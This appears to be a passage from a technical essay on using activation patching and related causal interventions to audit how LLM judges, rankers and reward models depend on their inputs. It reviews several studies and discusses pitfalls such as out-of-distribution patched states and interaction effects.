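*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025) is one of the closest studies to this set-up. The researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether a document answers a search query. For each of 100 queries, they used a document that people had marked as relevant in the clean run and one without that mark in the changed run. The unmarked documents came from the top 100 results of a keyword search, so many probably shared words with the query, which makes the swap harder than a random one. The researchers cut both documents to the length of the shorter, which may sometimes have removed the sentence that answered the query.

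Restoring states at the document's words had the largest effects in the early layers. States at the instruction's words mattered in the middle layers, and states at the last position mattered from about layer 15. At that layer, restoring the attention output at the last position recovered 35% of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also compared attention with causal effects. They scored each head by how strongly the query's words attended to the document's words, and how much this differed between relevant and irrelevant documents. The heads with the largest patching effects had high scores, but across all heads, scores and effects were only weakly related. An auditor who selected heads by attention alone would have picked many with little effect.

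To test whether the heads they had found were necessary, the researchers replaced the outputs of 80 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would get about 0.5 here, fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Replacing 80 random heads made no difference. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter as a group, though an average is an unusual input for later layers.

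*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varies a role description at the start of the prompt, describing the model as, for example, a "capable" or an "unreliable" search assistant. The template always has the same number of tokens, so token positions match across prompts. Among the negative descriptions, changing up to three words made ranking quality range from 0.094 to 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1.

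The effect of the role began at the role's own words in the early layers, reached the instruction in the middle layers and ended at the last position. Restoring states at the words of the query or document recovered almost none of the effect, even though those words came after the role and could have carried information about it. Wang and colleagues infer that the role interacts little with the query and document. The result shows that the effect mostly bypasses those positions, but the last position also receives information about the document, so the role and document could still interact there.

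Studies from 2026 extend this work to models built or prompted for grading. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted eight kinds of error into news summaries, including wrong names, wrong numbers and misspellings. Themis and Prometheus, two judges that other researchers had trained for grading, rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Restoring clean states at the changed words had the largest effect in the first few of the 32 layers. In both judges, attention in the middle layers carried the information to the last position, and the rating formed around layer 25 or 26. Restoring states in the early layers is close to undoing the edit, so the later part of the route is more informative.

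They used only pairs in which the error changed the rating, because the share restored is unreliable when the total difference is close to zero. Their results therefore describe how the judges process errors that change their ratings, but can't show how often a judge misses an error, which an audit of dependence would also have to measure.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the connections between components that produce a rating. They estimated each connection's importance from how much the sending component's output changes and how sensitive the rating is to what the receiving component gets. This shortcut avoids a separate run for each connection, so they checked the result by restoring the highest-ranked connections. In 21 of 25 combinations of five models and five tasks, restoring 200 connections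 or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in the expected rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of it.

Feldhus and colleagues also found that ratings and yes/no verdicts share many components but differ in the last steps. In one case, a model rated the similarity of two descriptions of the same scene 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To test whether the shared components carry the judgment, they copied the components' states from a prompt with a five-star rating into a yes/no prompt that should get a negative verdict. On an inference task, this made the verdict positive in 99.1% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but in at most 4.2% for the other four models. They attribute the failures mostly to the last, format-specific steps, but acknowledge that the copied states might also be format-specific. Either way, an auditor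 who asks only for a verdict may miss a change in the judgment behind it.

Reward models allow a more exact accounting because the reward is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. Each component adds to that state, so researchers can calculate its contribution to the reward without intervening on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with patching effects in two reward models built on Llama 3. For a pair of responses differing in helpfulness, the three largest contributions in one model came from its last three layers, while the three largest patching effects came from its first two. Over three pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for the other. Six comparisons are too few for a general estimate, but they show that a component can make a large contribution to the reward and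 still have a small causal effect.

Patching also differs from steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to an internal state. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found vectors in three judges that correspond to biases, such as a preference for answers attributed to a better-known model. Adding a vector reproduced biased scores on neutral inputs, and subtracting it removed the bias from biased ones. Random vectors of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. They claim only that these vectors are sufficient to control the bias, and leave the question of whether the judge normally works that way to mediation tests. That seems right, because adding a vector can change a score even if ordinary inputs never move the state in that direction.

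Most of these studies change the response or the document. To trace the question's effect, an auditor would keep the response the same and change the question, as in the pencil example.

### Unfamiliar states inside the network

The original objection to deletion was that an unfamiliar input may make the evaluator behave unusually. The same problem can arise inside the network, even when both prompts are realistic.

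The problem is most obvious when the changed run uses noise. An established version of patching adds large random numbers to the representation of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John from the earlier discussion of optimal ablation. Some of the model's heads attend to the name that should come next and copy it. With intact sentences, 58% of their attention went to the right name. After a swap that made the other name correct, they attended to that one instead, so they were still working normally. After noise, 26% of their attention went to one name and 21% to the other.

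This also affected the patched run. Restoring the heads that normally direct the copying fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. In another test using factual questions, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing and recommend swaps where possible, though they don't claim that the higher figures are illusory. Adding noise to an evaluator's question would be much like leaving it blank.

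A swap doesn't fully remove the problem, because the patched run mixes states from two inputs. In the pencil example, the restored state comes from a run with 6 pencils per box, while the rest of the network is still processing a question with 8. Li and Janson regarded such unnatural combinations as nearly unavoidable. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse when these combinations do harm.

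In their simplest example, states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both of which can occur, gives (1, 1), which can't occur because it is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Such a state does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a part of the network that no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It has three units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. No natural input activates the third. A researcher then adds the average difference between the classes to each of two inputs from class B. The network switches to class A both times, as the researcher expected, but for one of the inputs it does so only because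 the third unit has become active. The intervention seems to confirm that the network uses the average difference to tell A from B, even though the third unit plays no part in its normal operation.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. The results could still be right, but they have no general way to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. They recommend measuring how far the altered states diverge from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

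Nadaf's results may contain an example. In the helpfulness comparison, replacing the output of one first-layer component changed the reward by 30.3, while the rewards for the two responses in such pairs differed by only 6.4 on average. An effect several times the usual difference suggests that the reward model had entered an unusual state, perhaps because two responses with different wording don't line up position by position. The software Nadaf describes can flag patched states that lie far from normal ones, which would be a sensible check here.

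### Backups and interactions

A network can also respond to an intervention by getting the same information elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that replacing the 20 heads with the largest effects at the document's positions lowered the F1 score only from 0.91 to 0.90, and they suggest that other components held the same information. The document was clearly important to the judgment, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much the judgment depends on it. Similarly, when a solution restates the question and the auditor deletes only one copy, the evaluator can still read the other.

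Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this is part of a more general problem. There are two ways to patch. The auditor can restore a state from the clean run in the changed run, as above, or remove it by copying a state from the changed run into the clean run. The effect of removal is

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y;\,M \leftarrow M(x'))$$

It is natural to expect the same answer from both. But removal measures the effect of restoring the state plus an interaction:

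$$\text{INT} = r(x,y) - r(x',y;\,M \leftarrow M(x)) - r(x,y;\,M \leftarrow M(x')) + r(x',y)$$

The interaction is the part of the state's effect that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and this interaction.

Suppose two states carry the box size through a judge. Here is the share of the total effect that an auditor would attribute to either one:

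| How the states combine | Restore one | Remove one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100% | 0% | −100% |
| Each supplies half | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 100% | +100% |

In all three cases, the box size reaches the score through these two states. An auditor would miss this in the first case by only removing states, and in the last case by only restoring them.

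Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that transformers invite such interactions. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so information can always travel around whatever component the auditor alters. Later layers then combine the two in nonlinear ways. The interaction has an upper limit:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the swap moves the state, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the state, and the last term is the greatest curvature of the later computation $\Psi$. Small edits therefore tend to produce small interactions, and a linear $\Psi$ produces none.

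Their experiments support this. They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads once by the effect of restoring each head and once by the effect of removing it. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.92 when the names swapped places and 0.51 when unrelated names replaced them. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15, so the two methods ranked the heads very differently.

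Restoring one head raised the preference for the right name by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Removing it lowered the preference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect, because its interaction was −2.28. Restoring heads one at a time instead underestimated those that detect repeated words, because they help only when later heads use their output. The studies by Liu et al., Wang et al. and Vasava et al. mainly restored states, so the small effects of some individual heads could have a similar explanation.

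The effect of removing a group of components can be impossible to predict from any single component's score. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Removing those 26 lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is removed.

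Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. An auditor can measure it for one state with four runs by patching in both directions. Using two similar questions keeps the interaction small but can hide parts of the mechanism. When the names swapped places, both sentences still contained a repeated name, and several heads that respond to repetition dropped out of the top 26. Comparing two pencil problems that differ only in box size likewise can't reveal a component that checks whether the question is about pencils.

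### What the route shows about dependence

Patching can support a claim about how the question affects the score inside the evaluator, which comparing scores alone cannot do. But patching breaks down the total effect of one particular change to the input. If that change is a poor test of whether the evaluator depends on the question, tracing its effect precisely won't make it a better test.

Evaluator B gives 0.9 under any real question and 0.4 under a blank. If an auditor pads the blank prompt to the right length and uses it for the changed run, patching may trace the whole difference of 0.5 to one head that detects an empty field, and restoring that head may recover all of the difference. That finding would be correct, but B still ignores the content of questions. If the auditor uses two real questions instead, B's score is the same in both runs, so patching has no effect to trace.

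The route also doesn't reveal what a state represents. In the judge example, the state at the "6" might carry the box size, or it might only make the judge more lenient under the original question. The auditor can test this by crossing two questions with two responses, as before. Under the question with 8 pencils, the judge gives the correct solution to the original −2.2 and the misreading +2.2. If the state carries the box size, restoring its value from the original question should raise the first score and lower the second, say to +0.66 and −0.66. If it only affects leniency, both scores should rise. (For each response, the restored state has to come from a run with that same response.)

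A judge that only checks whether the response's numbers appear in the question would also pass this test. Before examining the network's internals, the auditor can rule this out with the earlier pair of questions in which the box size and the price are swapped.
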